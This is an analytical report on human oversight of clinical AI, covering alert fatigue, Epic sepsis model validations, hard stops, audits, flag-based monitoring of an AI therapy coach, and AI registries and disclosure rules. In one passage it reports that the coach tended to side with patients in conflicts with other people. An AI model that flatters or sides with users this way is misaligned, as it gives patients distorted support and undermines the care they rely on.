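Most warnings don't call for any action. In *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients*, only one alert in eleven justified doing something before the patient's next regular visit. For the rest, clinicians were already managing the problem or it didn't matter for that patient. A doctor who dismissed all such alerts unread would be right ten times out of eleven and would save time. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) suggest in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* that clinicians may be "probability matching", or responding to an alarm about as often as it is useful. If so, ignoring alerts is partly a reasonable response to bad ones, and telling clinicians to concentrate won't stop it.

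Rare errors are also hard to watch for. In *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health*, Scult, Havlik and colleagues (2026) cite research in which even highly motivated people struggled to stay alert to rare events for more than 30 minutes. As an AI tool improves, its reviewers see fewer errors, and their work becomes more like watching for rare events.

Ancker and colleagues measured how the number and repetition of alerts affected whether clinicians accepted them. They analysed about 1.3 million reminders (for example, that a patient is due for a vaccine) and 326,000 drug alerts received by 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York between 2010 and mid-2013. The typical clinician accepted about a fifth of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts. The likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% for each additional reminder per visit, and by another 10% for every five-point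 rise in the percentage of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. Once clinicians had overridden a drug alert, they overrode its repeats 99.9% of the time.

If each extra reminder per visit cuts acceptance by 30% and the effect compounds, three extra reminders would cut it by about two-thirds. But the 30% figure comes from comparing clinicians who receive many reminders with clinicians who receive few, so it doesn't prove that the same doctor pays less attention when more reminders appear. Doctors also have a good reason to dismiss repeated warnings, since they have already considered them for that patient.

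The same data count against two popular explanations. Clinicians who saw more patients did not accept fewer alerts, and acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not generally decline over the following months. (In an earlier study that Ancker and colleagues cite, responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial did fall, from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.) Removing useless and repeated alerts therefore looks more promising than redesigning old ones.

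Timing matters too. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened the chart to do something else. The review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reports that in some cases nurses switched off the alarms from wearable monitors, and it found mainly negative effects in 30 of 48 studies of these alerts.

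### Why a co-signing request is another alert

Co-signing requests interrupt other work, look much alike and rarely concern a real error. In the example hospital from the discussion of double checks, 1 in 50 requests would involve a wrong decision, so true alarms would be even rarer than they were among the drug alerts for older patients.

The requests would also add to an already full inbox. In focus groups for *Understanding the management of electronic test result notifications in the outpatient setting*, one primary care doctor described getting 60 to 70 notifications a day and spending two or three minutes on each, or two to three and a half hours in total. Twenty co-signing requests at the same pace would take another 40 to 60 minutes.

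Fatigue would be harder to notice among co-signers than among prescribers. Prescribers can most easily dismiss a drug alert by overriding it, and a hospital can at least count the overrides. For co-signers, the easiest response is to approve the request, but one who approves 99% of requests may be exhausted or may have competent colleagues and a good tool.

### Override rates for drug alerts

*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of drug interaction alerts (95% interval 73.0% to 86.7%). *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) estimates 90% from 16 studies and reports that the rate stayed high even after hospitals substantially cut the number of alerts.

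Neither average is a good guide to the rate at a particular hospital. Override rates in the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%, and some rates elsewhere fall outside that range. In Saudi Arabia, *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists’ Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems* found that physicians accepted between 71% and 78% of medication alerts, depending on whether the patient was in the emergency room, on a ward or at a clinic.

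A high override rate doesn't mean that every override is a mistake. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* describes a large teaching hospital where prescribers overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts classed as very severe. Pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended a change in only 3.2% of them, and prescribers accepted 79.2% of those recommendations, so about 25 of every 1,000 reviews led to a changed prescription. This is one of the few measurements of what a second professional adds after the first has dismissed a warning. Whether the changes justify the reviews depends on how dangerous the original prescriptions were.

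In other studies, most overrides were inappropriate. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. Only five of their 44 studies looked at what happened to patients.

Researchers don't agree on how to tell when clinicians have alert fatigue. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found that only one defined a way to measure it. They recommend looking for a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. To apply that to co-signing, a hospital would need to know how many errors its co-signers caught when the scheme was new.

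Alerts can still be useful. *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a review for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), found moderate evidence that medication alerts and similar support reduce errors, and weaker evidence that they prevent injuries from drugs. Even a warning that clinicians usually dismiss can prevent harm if they heed it in the right cases.

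### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe response to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record systems to many American hospitals, released a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested it on 38,455 stays at their own hospital. The counts below are calculated from figures in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021).

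| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| All stays | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

About 7% of the stays involved sepsis, and 18% triggered an alert. The model detected a third of the sepsis cases, and roughly one alert in eight was correct. Random alerts would have been correct about one time in fifteen, so the model's alerts were less than twice as likely to be correct.

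Many of the correct alerts were not much help either. Only 183 of them were for patients with sepsis who did not get antibiotics in time. A clinician would have had to respond to alerts on about 38 hospital stays to find one such patient.

Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, while the researchers found 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. AUC is the probability that the model scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened. The researchers used a stricter definition and ignored scores produced after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its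 definition was not the one that matters to patients.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can train on their own patients' data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. For each system, they chose the alert threshold that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

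| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Threshold (scores run from 0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Alerted visits that involved sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case of sepsis in the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of a usable early score | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

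The new version beat the old one everywhere. On the same patients and at the same 60% catch rate, 7% to 14% of the old version's alerted visits involved sepsis. Even with the new version, about three-quarters or more of the alerted patients did not have sepsis. MetroHealth had the highest AUC but a lower share of correct alerts than Oregon, because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth.

The 60% figure also overstates how much sepsis the model catches, because it excludes patients who developed sepsis before the model had a reliable score. These patients made up 30% of cases at Michigan, so the threshold would catch about 42% of all sepsis there.

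One patient can trigger many sepsis alerts. At Michigan, Wong and colleagues found sepsis in 13% of visits with alerts, but only 3% of individual alerts came in the 12 hours before it began. They calculated that silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would greatly reduce the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones would still be false.

In August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first. Wong and colleagues did not test whether the second version saves lives.

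### A warning that clinicians could not click past

If clinicians ignore a warning, the hospital can turn it into a hard stop, which blocks the order. A soft stop only asks the clinician to acknowledge the warning. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* notes that some hard stops let the clinician continue only after consulting a pharmacist or a specialist. Requiring this consultation is very close to mandatory co-signing.

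Brian Strom and colleagues tested such a stop in a randomised trial at two Philadelphia hospitals in 2006 and 2007. It was meant to prevent clinicians from prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, because patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. For about half of the 1,981 clinicians, the computer blocked the combination unless they certified that the patient needed it. Penn Medicine, the university health system that ran the trial, says certifying was deliberately inconvenient, and International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports that the prescriber had to phone the pharmacy. For the other clinicians, a pharmacist intervened, as was usual at the hospitals.

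Clinicians gave up the order after 111 of 194 hard stops (57%), compared with 20 of 148 alerts in the control group (14%). After six months, the university's review board ended the trial because four patients had received needed drugs too late, warfarin in two cases and the antibiotic in the other two. None of the four came to harm. The board had initially rejected the trial because it thought the hard stop would so obviously work that withholding it from the control group would be unethical.

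At the control group's rate, clinicians would have given up about 26 of the 194 orders anyway, so the hard stop prevented about 85 more. Four treatments were delayed, or about one for every 21 additional orders stopped, but four is too few for a precise ratio. The trial counted orders, not bleeds, so it can't show whether the stop prevented more harm than it risked. Some of the prevented orders may have been justified. Penn Medicine reports that about 300 of its patients a year still receive both drugs, sometimes for good reason, as with some HIV patients.

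Fatigue from this alert can't explain the delays. There were 194 hard stops for roughly 1,000 clinicians, so most clinicians never saw one. A co-signing rule for all AI-assisted decisions would block orders many times a day. TechTarget describes a review of hard stops in which one study attributed clinicians' acceptance of the stops to how rarely they appeared.

A hospital that adopts co-signing therefore has to decide what happens when nobody answers the request. If the order waits, some patients will get urgent treatment late. If clinicians can go ahead alone in an emergency, busy ones may start to describe ordinary cases as emergencies. After the trial, the Philadelphia hospitals settled on having a pharmacist phone any prescriber who orders both drugs.

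### Risk tiers

The other remedies send fewer cases to the second person. Risk tiers do this by sorting cases by how much harm a mistake could cause. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* cites a comparison in which clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe drug alerts where the system sorted alerts into tiers, and 34% where it didn't. A rate of 100% suggests that clinicians could not easily continue past those alerts, so hard stops may explain some of the difference.

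Prescribers at the teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of "very severe" alerts, so the label clearly isn't enough to make them heed a warning. Nearly half of these concerned a single combination of two types of blood thinner, and the system didn't take enough account of the individual patient. Narrower alerts can do better. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined warnings about painkillers that appeared only for patients whose genes make them break the drugs down slowly. Clinicians accepted 63% of 2,361 alerts, with yearly rates between 60% and 66% from 2020 to 2024. They accepted only 40% when the patient had taken such painkillers before.

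These studies measured how clinicians responded, not how many errors went undetected in the lower tiers. In the illustrative hospital, a co-signer who reviews only the 2,000 riskiest decisions never sees the 80 errors among the other 8,000. Ray and colleagues warn that making alerts more specific can produce dangerous misses.

The AI can also put a case in the wrong tier. If a thyroid tool classifies a cancer as benign, the plan is to do nothing, which looks like a low-risk decision. A hospital can avoid this by setting the tier based on the patient's condition and the type of task, before anyone sees the AI's answer.

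### Confidence thresholds

A threshold sends a case to a clinician when the software's score passes a set value or when its output is uncertain. The sepsis studies are the nearest large-scale evidence, though Epic's score expresses the patient's risk, not the certainty of the prediction. Wong and colleagues measured how well the score separated patients with sepsis from those without, but they didn't test whether sending only some cases to a clinician reduces errors.

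Their results show that a threshold that works at one hospital can work badly at another. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of cases, while Emory needed 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have had fewer alerts but missed many more patients, and nobody would have known without a local test.

A review threshold based on the software's confidence, like Rajpurkar's proposal for chest X-rays, misses wrong answers given with high confidence, and automation bias makes the first clinician likely to accept them too. Requiring review at higher confidence levels would catch some of these errors, but most of the additional requests would be about correct answers.

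### Random audits

In a random audit, every case has the same chance of review, however safe it looks. The audit can therefore reveal kinds of error that nobody anticipated, including errors made with high confidence, but it prevents very few errors. If the illustrative hospital audits 5% of its 10,000 decisions, it will look at about 10 of the 200 errors that the first clinicians missed. If the audit is retrospective, those 10 patients will already have had the wrong treatment. Utah's plan to review 5–10% of prescription renewals has the same limitation.

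The sample is also small for measuring error rates. Suppose the auditors check 500 decisions and find all 10 errors among them. The estimated error rate is 2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 3.7%. If the true rate rose from 2% to 3% after a software update, one such audit could easily miss the change. No trial appears to have measured whether random audits of AI-assisted decisions reduce harm to patients.

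### Sending only flagged cases to a clinician

Scult and colleagues describe the largest recent example of monitoring by flags. Grow Therapy, an American mental health company, offers its patients an AI coach between therapy sessions, and the report covers 352,649 conversations over ten months. The coach may not diagnose, prescribe or handle a crisis. The company monitors it in two stages:

1. While the patient is chatting, a second language model checks each of the patient's messages for signs of danger, such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis or violence at home. If the concern is serious, the system pauses the conversation, shows a crisis line and notifies the patient's therapist, who decides whether to restore access.
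2. Another model scores every conversation for qualities such as empathy, safety and effectiveness. Clinicians then review a selection, giving priority to safety events and choosing low-scoring and unusually long conversations more often. They also review a random sample of unflagged conversations.

The first stage screens what the patient writes for signs of danger. If there are none, bad advice from the coach still reaches the patient, and a clinician may see it later or never.

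Clinicians confirmed low quality in flagged conversations about four times as often as they found it in unflagged ones. The flags are clearly useful for deciding what to read first. Scult and colleagues also say that they capture a "substantial proportion" of the problems, but that depends on how many conversations the system flags, which they don't report. If the fourfold difference holds for all conversations, the shares are:

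| Conversations flagged | Poor conversations that are among the flagged |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4% |
| 5% | 17% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 20% | 50% |

With 5% flagged, clinicians who read every flagged conversation would still miss five out of six poor ones. To catch half of the poor conversations, the system would have to flag a fifth of all conversations, or about 70,000 of the 352,649. The random sample of unflagged conversations should let the company calculate its actual miss rate, but the report doesn't give one. It also doesn't compare flagging with full review, or say whether the reviewers knew which conversations the model had flagged. If they knew, that could have inflated the fourfold difference.

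The clinicians' reviews did lead to improvements. The clinicians found that the safety system was unnecessarily sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis services, and the company adjusted it. They also noticed that the coach tended to side with the patient in conflicts with other people. This was partly because it retained too much of the patient's earlier account, so the company shortened its memory. The report says that later evaluation confirmed both improvements but gives no figures. Three of the five authors work for Grow Therapy, a fourth advises it, and the fifth collaborates with it on research.

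This kind of monitoring is easier to accept because the coach isn't supposed to make treatment decisions, so the company can let a conversation continue and review it afterwards. The check on a drug order would have to finish before the patient received the drug, and every flagged order would wait for a clinician, with the same risk of delay as in the Philadelphia trial.

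## What validation registries record and who must file

A hospital can target its second reviews well only if it knows which patients a tool gets wrong. Hundreds of hospitals were already using Epic's first sepsis model when researchers in Michigan reported that it missed two-thirds of cases. A validation registry should share such results with every other hospital that uses the tool or is thinking of buying it. Most existing registries contain only a description of the tool, often written by its maker.

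### What a useful entry would hold

For the thyroid ultrasound tool, a useful entry would hold at least:

- the name of the tool, its version number and the date of that version
- the intended use, including which patients, users and ultrasound machines it suits, and where nobody should use it
- the training data: which hospitals the scans came from, in which years, and how the developers established which nodules were malignant
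- results from external tests, with the number of missed cancers and false alarms in each patient group
- results from hospitals that have tested it on their own patients
- a history of updates, and whether anyone repeated the tests after each one
- monitoring results since the launch, such as how often clinicians override it
- incidents in which it harmed a patient or nearly did
- who paid for the tool and for the tests

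The rest of the entry is useful only if the version number is accurate. An update can change which patients a tool flags, as it did with the mammography software Transpara, so a hospital that relies on results for one version while running another could be badly misled about some of its patients.

Developers can fill in most of these fields before the first sale, but the local results, the override rates and many of the incident reports have to come from hospitals. A registry that takes filings only from developers will therefore lack local results like the one from Michigan.

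Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) gives an example of what a monitoring field could contain. Medicare is testing AI that helps decide in advance whether to pay for certain treatments. In Texas, the software approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them, so the clinicians approved about 22 of every 38 requests that the software had not. These figures concern payment, not treatment, but a buyer could learn a lot from the same two figures for a diagnostic tool. The Texas figures became public only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records.

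### Aidoc's entry in the CHAI registry

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems and technology companies, announced a public registry of model cards in February 2025. CHAI's *Applied Model Card* describes the template, which covers a tool's intended use, performance and risks, and how it meets CHAI's principles for responsible AI. The worked example is a live entry, Aidoc's *BriefCase-Triage for Intracranial Hemorrhage (ICH)*. The software analyses head CT scans for bleeding inside the skull and alerts specialists to suspicious scans so they can review those first.

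| Field | What Aidoc has entered |
|---|---|
| Release stage | Cleared by the FDA (number K221240) and on sale |
| Version and release date | ICH-02-RT, May 2022 |
| Availability | US, EU, UK, Canada, Australia and four other countries |
| Intended use | Flagging suspected bleeds to help specialists set priorities |
| Primary users | Emergency physicians, radiologists, neurosurgeons and other trained specialists |
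| How to use it | Treat the preview image in the alert as information only, not as a basis for diagnosis |
| Target population | Patients aged 18 and over |
| Out-of-scope settings | Anything other than triage, and any user without the right training |
| Compatibility | Works independently of the hospital's record system |

The entry is clear about the tool, its version and its purpose, and it includes the public summary of the FDA clearance. Clinicians are most likely to need the line on out-of-scope settings. An emergency doctor who takes the lack of an alert to mean there is no bleed is using the tool for something other than triage, and the hospital could train staff on this before the software goes live.

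Few entries are likely to be as careful as this one. CHAI (2024) thanks an Aidoc employee, Demetri Giannikopoulos, among the people who worked on the template, and a company has good reason to carefully prepare a card that other developers will copy.

Academic model cards disclose different information. The Radiological Society of North America collects cards for research models, including one for *Precise Image-level CT Localization of Intracranial Hemorrhage* (2024), a model that also looks for bleeding on head CT. The card names the type of neural network, describes how the researchers trained it in stages, and links to the code and the trained model. A hospital with the right staff could run that model on its own old scans. Commercial developers rarely allow this, and CHAI doesn't require it. Orr-Ewing (2025), who directs CHAI's strategy and policy, describes the arrangement as vendors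 sharing as much as possible "without compromising IP".

CHAI's format has the practical advantage that computers can read it. HL7, which sets standards for exchanging health data, includes a machine-readable copy of the Aidoc card in its material on AI transparency. Hospital software could in principle compare the version on the card with the version it is running and warn someone when they differ.

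### From a listing to proof of benefit

A registry listing, a completed model card, regulatory clearance and proof of benefit are all different, but buyers can easily confuse them.

A listing shows that a tool exists, and a completed model card shows that the developer has answered the questions on a form. According to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI creates central repository for AI model cards*, CHAI planned a mostly automated check of whether each card is complete and follows the instructions. Merage Ghane, who directs CHAI's work on responsible AI, said the aim was to make sure that "everything is where it's supposed to be". Developers who pass get what the article calls a CHAI "stamp of approval". The stamp doesn't depend on a test of the tool itself, though the card has a box to tick if an independent third party has validated the tool.

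A CHAI model card can be accurate even if nobody outside the developer has tested the tool. CHAI's own publicity has blurred the difference between documenting a tool and validating it. Healthcare Dive reported at the launch that the coalition wanted to help buyers "shop between validated AI products".

Clearance is a stronger claim because a regulator has examined evidence. Aidoc's tool went through 510(k), the FDA's most common route, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Innolitics' *K221240*, an annotated copy of the FDA record, describes a retrospective study of 220 cases from five American clinical sites. The study measured how many bleeds the software detected, how often it correctly left a scan unflagged, and how fast the notification arrived.

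A study of this size can show that the software broadly works, but it gives little information about particular groups of patients. For illustration, if 110 of the 220 patients had a bleed and the software flagged 99 of them, the detection rate would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 83% to 94%. If 22 of the bleeds came from one site and the software flagged 20 of those, the interval for that site would run from about 72% to 97%. A field for results by patient group is therefore nearly useless unless it also gives the number of patients in each group.

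A retrospective study also cannot show that patients do better. Faster alerts might save lives, or radiologists might get to the bleeds just as quickly without them, or false alarms might delay the reading of someone else's scan. To find out, researchers would have to compare what happens to patients with and without the tool, as the Swedish mammography trial did. Such evidence is scarce. *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI*, an opinion article in The Regulatory Review by Michael Craige, who runs a company called Precoh, puts the share of cleared AI devices supported by a randomised trial at under 2%.

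The four don't have to come in that order. A hospital could run a good randomised trial of a risk score that its own staff built, and so have proof of benefit for a tool with no clearance, card or listing.

### Who files and who checks

Registries differ in who supplies the information and whether the law makes them do it.

| Scheme | Who files | Compulsory? | Who checks | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
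| CHAI registry | Developers | No | CHAI, mostly by software, for completeness | The model card |
| FDA list of AI-enabled devices | Nobody; the FDA compiles it | No, but authorisation to sell the device is | FDA staff, before authorisation | Device, company, date, specialty and links to FDA records |
| EUDAMED (EU medical devices) | Manufacturers | Yes, since May 2026 | An outside body certifies most AI devices | Device, risk class and certificate |
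| EU AI Act database | Providers of stand-alone high-risk AI | From December 2027 | Mostly the provider | Purpose, outline of data and logic, instructions for use |
| Assess-AI (American College of Radiology) | Radiology departments | No | The College compares AI results with radiologists' reports | Very little; participants get their own results |
| Health AI Register (Netherlands) | Vendors, with the register's editors | No | The editors | Product details and published studies |
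| UK device register | Manufacturers | Yes | The medicines and devices regulator, for basic details | Mainly the manufacturer and type of device |

The compulsory registries mostly record a tool's identity and legal status. Buyers looking for test results will find more in the voluntary registries, but developers don't have to file with those.

The FDA list is the longest public record of clinical AI in the United States. Craige counts more than 1,450 authorised devices by the end of 2025, 295 of them cleared that year. The FDA compiles the list from its own decisions, partly by searching for AI terms in the summaries that companies publish, and warns that it isn't complete. A hospital can use it to check a vendor's claim of clearance. For performance data, the hospital has to follow the link to the summary. Craige cites a 2025 analysis that found most of these summaries gave too little detail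 on study design, sample size and the make-up of the patient group. Reports of harm go into a separate FDA database.

Europe will have two databases with different contents. Medical devices go into EUDAMED, where registration became compulsory on 28 May 2026. EUDAMED sorts devices by type and risk class, not by whether they use AI, so buyers can't get a ready list of clinical AI from it. EU device law requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and devices in the highest risk class, which excludes most diagnostic software.

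Providers must give more detail about how a system works in the AI Act database, including a basic description of its data and logic. But the database covers stand-alone systems in the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as software that sorts emergency patients by urgency. Providers don't have to register AI there if it is high-risk because it is a medical device. The thyroid tool would therefore appear only in EUDAMED, where the public would learn who makes it and who certified it, but probably not how often it misses a cancer.

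Assess-AI comes closest to collecting local results. Radiology departments send in what the AI found and what the radiologist reported, and the American College of Radiology shows each department how often the two agree and how it compares with other departments. The College also publishes a catalogue of imaging AI and invites manufacturers to add details about their training data. The experiments on automation bias reveal a weakness in Assess-AI's design. If a radiologist accepts a wrong AI result, the report and the AI agree, and the registry counts the error as a success. A registry could catch some of these errors by also using later diagnoses, as the Swedish trial did to count missed cancers.

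CHAI also planned in 2025 to add a feature for health systems to report how a tool performs on their own patients, all using the same measures, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI embarks on post-deployment monitoring for AI as FDA oversight lags*. CHAI's Brian Anderson said that hospitals did not yet have a place to pool this information. If enough hospitals took part, the registry would be far more useful than a collection of vendors' cards, because a buyer could look for results from a hospital like its own. However, hospitals would be publishing figures that may embarrass them or their suppliers.

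The Health AI Register grew out of a catalogue of radiology software with European certification, set up by researchers at Radboud University Medical Center in Nijmegen. Its editors link each product to peer-reviewed studies of it, so a page with no studies suggests that the editors found none. No law requires vendors to list their products or keep their pages up to date.

Britain has no general register of clinical AI. Manufacturers must register medical devices with the regulator, but the public record contains too little information to help anyone judge a tool. NHS England, which runs England's health service, keeps a registry of suppliers of AI note-taking software, who certify for themselves that they meet its standards.

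Hospitals rarely have to file anything. One exception is the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs its own hospitals and, like other federal agencies, must publish an annual inventory of the AI it uses. Such an inventory can show that a tool is in use, which a developer's filing can't, but it contains little about how well the tool performs.

### The American disclosure rule and its repeal

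Since January 2025, American companies that sell electronic health record software have had to disclose how they built and tested the predictive tools they supply. The government has repealed this requirement, effective 28 December 2026.

The duty came from HTI-1, a rule that ONC (2024), the federal office for health information technology, published in January 2024. ONC certifies health record software. Certification is voluntary for vendors, but most want it because hospitals rely on it to take part in some Medicare programmes. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that vendors did not have to offer predictive tools but had to document any they did offer. The rule defined these tools as any technology that learns relationships from training data and then produces a prediction, classification, recommendation,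 evaluation or analysis.

For each tool, the vendor had to provide 31 "source attributes", which fell into nine groups:

- details of the tool and its output
- its purpose
- cautions about uses outside its scope
- how the developers built it, and from what data
- what they did to make it fair
- how they validated it externally
- its measured performance
- how they maintain it
- how often they update it and recheck its performance

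This is close to the ideal entry described at the start of the section, apart from the incident reports. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), users had to be able to reach the information in plain language, either on the screen or through a link. Vendors also had to assess and manage the risks of each tool. But the rule did not require the disclosed results to be good, and for some attributes, including those on external testing, a vendor could comply by indicating that it had no information. The rule gave the information only to users of the software, so a hospital still choosing between two vendors had to ask each of them for it.

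ONC proposed to drop the requirement about a year after it began. The proposal would have removed 34 of the 60 certification criteria, according to Reed Smith. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, counts 14 criteria removed in the final rule, HTI-5, with seven revised and 39 left alone. But ONC still made the AI cuts it had proposed, removing the source attributes, the risk management requirements and the duty to keep both up to date.

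ONC released the rule on 26 October 2026 and published it two days later. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a procedural review for Congress, confirms that the rule takes effect in December, except for a few provisions that take effect on 1 January 2027. The disclosure duty is therefore still in force in early December, but only for about three more weeks.

ONC's reasons, as summarised in Nonalgorithmic, were that clinicians rarely opened the model cards while caring for patients and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. ONC also considers the safety of algorithms a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care. The government expects HTI-5 as a whole to save $1.55 billion, with the AI provisions accounting for only part of that.

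The first reason is probably true, but it isn't enough to support ONC's case for the removal. A doctor on a night shift has no time to read about training data. Most of the public comments opposed the removal, and some pointed out that the cards' main readers were the hospital staff who buy, approve and monitor software. They open a card when they choose a tool or investigate a problem, perhaps a few times in all, so counts of clinicians' use would be low even if the cards worked well. The requirement had also existed for only about a year when ONC proposed to end it, which is hardly long enough for a typical hospital to complete a round of purchases.

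The argument about the FDA works for devices such as the thyroid tool, but not for the many risk scores in health records that fall outside FDA review, where HTI-1 mattered most. According to Nonalgorithmic, the only federal minimum standard left for these scores is the nondiscrimination rule, which concerns unfair treatment of protected groups. A sepsis score could satisfy that rule if it performed equally badly for everyone.

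Hospitals can still demand the same information. Nonalgorithmic recommends writing the 31 attributes into purchase contracts and asking for them again at every update. A large hospital group can probably insist on this, but a small rural hospital that depends on one vendor for its entire record system has much less leverage. Craige argues that the repeal only moves the work from the developer, who has the facts, to each buyer. California's SB 503 will fill part of the gap when it takes effect four days after the repeal.

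The repeal may also lead fewer vendors to publish cards in the CHAI registry. CHAI designed its card to help vendors comply with HTI-1, so a company that already had to collect the information could publish it with little extra effort. From 28 December, vendors no longer have to collect it, and their only reason to publish is commercial pressure from buyers.

Craige would have kept the attributes but made them machine-readable, with a separate record for each version, so that hospitals, insurers and accreditation bodies could check them continuously. Because software can read cards that doctors don't have time to open, this would have addressed ONC's complaint better than repeal does.

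### Tools that nobody has to register

After 28 December, much of the clinical AI in American hospitals will be outside every compulsory national scheme. The largest group is decision-support software that meets the FDA's four criteria for staying outside device regulation. An example is a program that uses a patient's age, diagnoses and blood tests to estimate the risk of readmission within a month. Unless state law requires more, its vendor won't have to register it anywhere or disclose how well it works.

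Models that hospitals build for themselves were never properly covered. HTI-1 applied to tools supplied through certified record software, so it didn't cover a score written by a hospital's own data team. The FDA seldom reviews such models either. European law is a little stricter. A hospital that makes a device for its own use must publish a declaration identifying it, but doesn't have to enter it in EUDAMED. Because hospitals train these tools on their own data, they may be the best suited to local patients, but also the hardest for anyone else to learn from.

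General-purpose chatbots don't have to be registered because the law defines a medical device by its maker's intended use. A chatbot sold for writing and research doesn't become a device just because doctors ask it for diagnoses. Software that drafts clinical notes is a borderline case. In the United States it usually counts as an administrative tool, but NHS England's guidance treats note-taking software that summarises a consultation as a medical device, so it must go on the British register.

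The FDA is reconsidering part of this. *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the agency published a discussion paper in August on the risks and promise of generative AI in patient care, and that by November patients, clinicians and companies had sent in hundreds of comments. But the consultation is about medical devices. An endocrinologist who pastes a thyroid report into an ordinary chatbot and asks whether to biopsy would probably still be using a tool that no register of medical AI lists.

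## Whether registries make the tools in use safer

A registry can make care safer only if someone files test results for a tool, the results are accurate, hospitals read them, and someone then fixes the weak tools or stops using them.

Some cases drop out at every step. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 hospitals each use a different tool with a serious weakness. The registry has test results for 70 of the tools, and the results reveal the weakness in 35 of them. Half of the hospitals using those 35 tools read the registry entry, and half of those that read it act on it. About nine hospitals end up with a safer tool. If a new law forced developers to file results for all 100 tools, that number would rise only to about 13.

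Nobody knows the real percentages. Researchers have studied the first step in some detail and the later ones much less.

### How many tools have results on record

In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) examined every AI device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They followed the links in FDA records to ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's register of clinical trials, and then looked for publications.

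| Evidence on public record | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| FDA authorisation | 1,357 | 100% |
| A registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Trial results posted on ClinicalTrials.gov | 12 | 0.9% |
| A peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| A trial whose main outcome was patients' health | 3 | 0.2% |

The last row covers outcomes such as death, serious illness and quality of life. Most of the other trials measured only accuracy. Radiology had 1,059 of the devices but only three of the registered trials.

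The figure of three is probably too low. It could easily leave out trials that researchers ran after clearance or that the FDA record doesn't link to. The Swedish researchers behind the MASAI mammography trial, for instance, were testing a screening programme, not preparing an FDA application. MedTech Dive reports that an earlier audit by Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues found 148 devices with prospective tests, 22 of them in randomised trials. That audit covered fewer devices but found over four times as many with prospective tests as Abulibdeh and colleagues found with registered trials. Four of the 34 registered trials weren't prospective, according to the table in Abulibdeh and colleagues' paper. Their study also had no comparison group of non-AI devices, so it can't show whether AI devices are worse than the rest.

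Even so, a hospital that looks up a device in the FDA's records will usually find no trial, which matters to a buyer even if one exists elsewhere.

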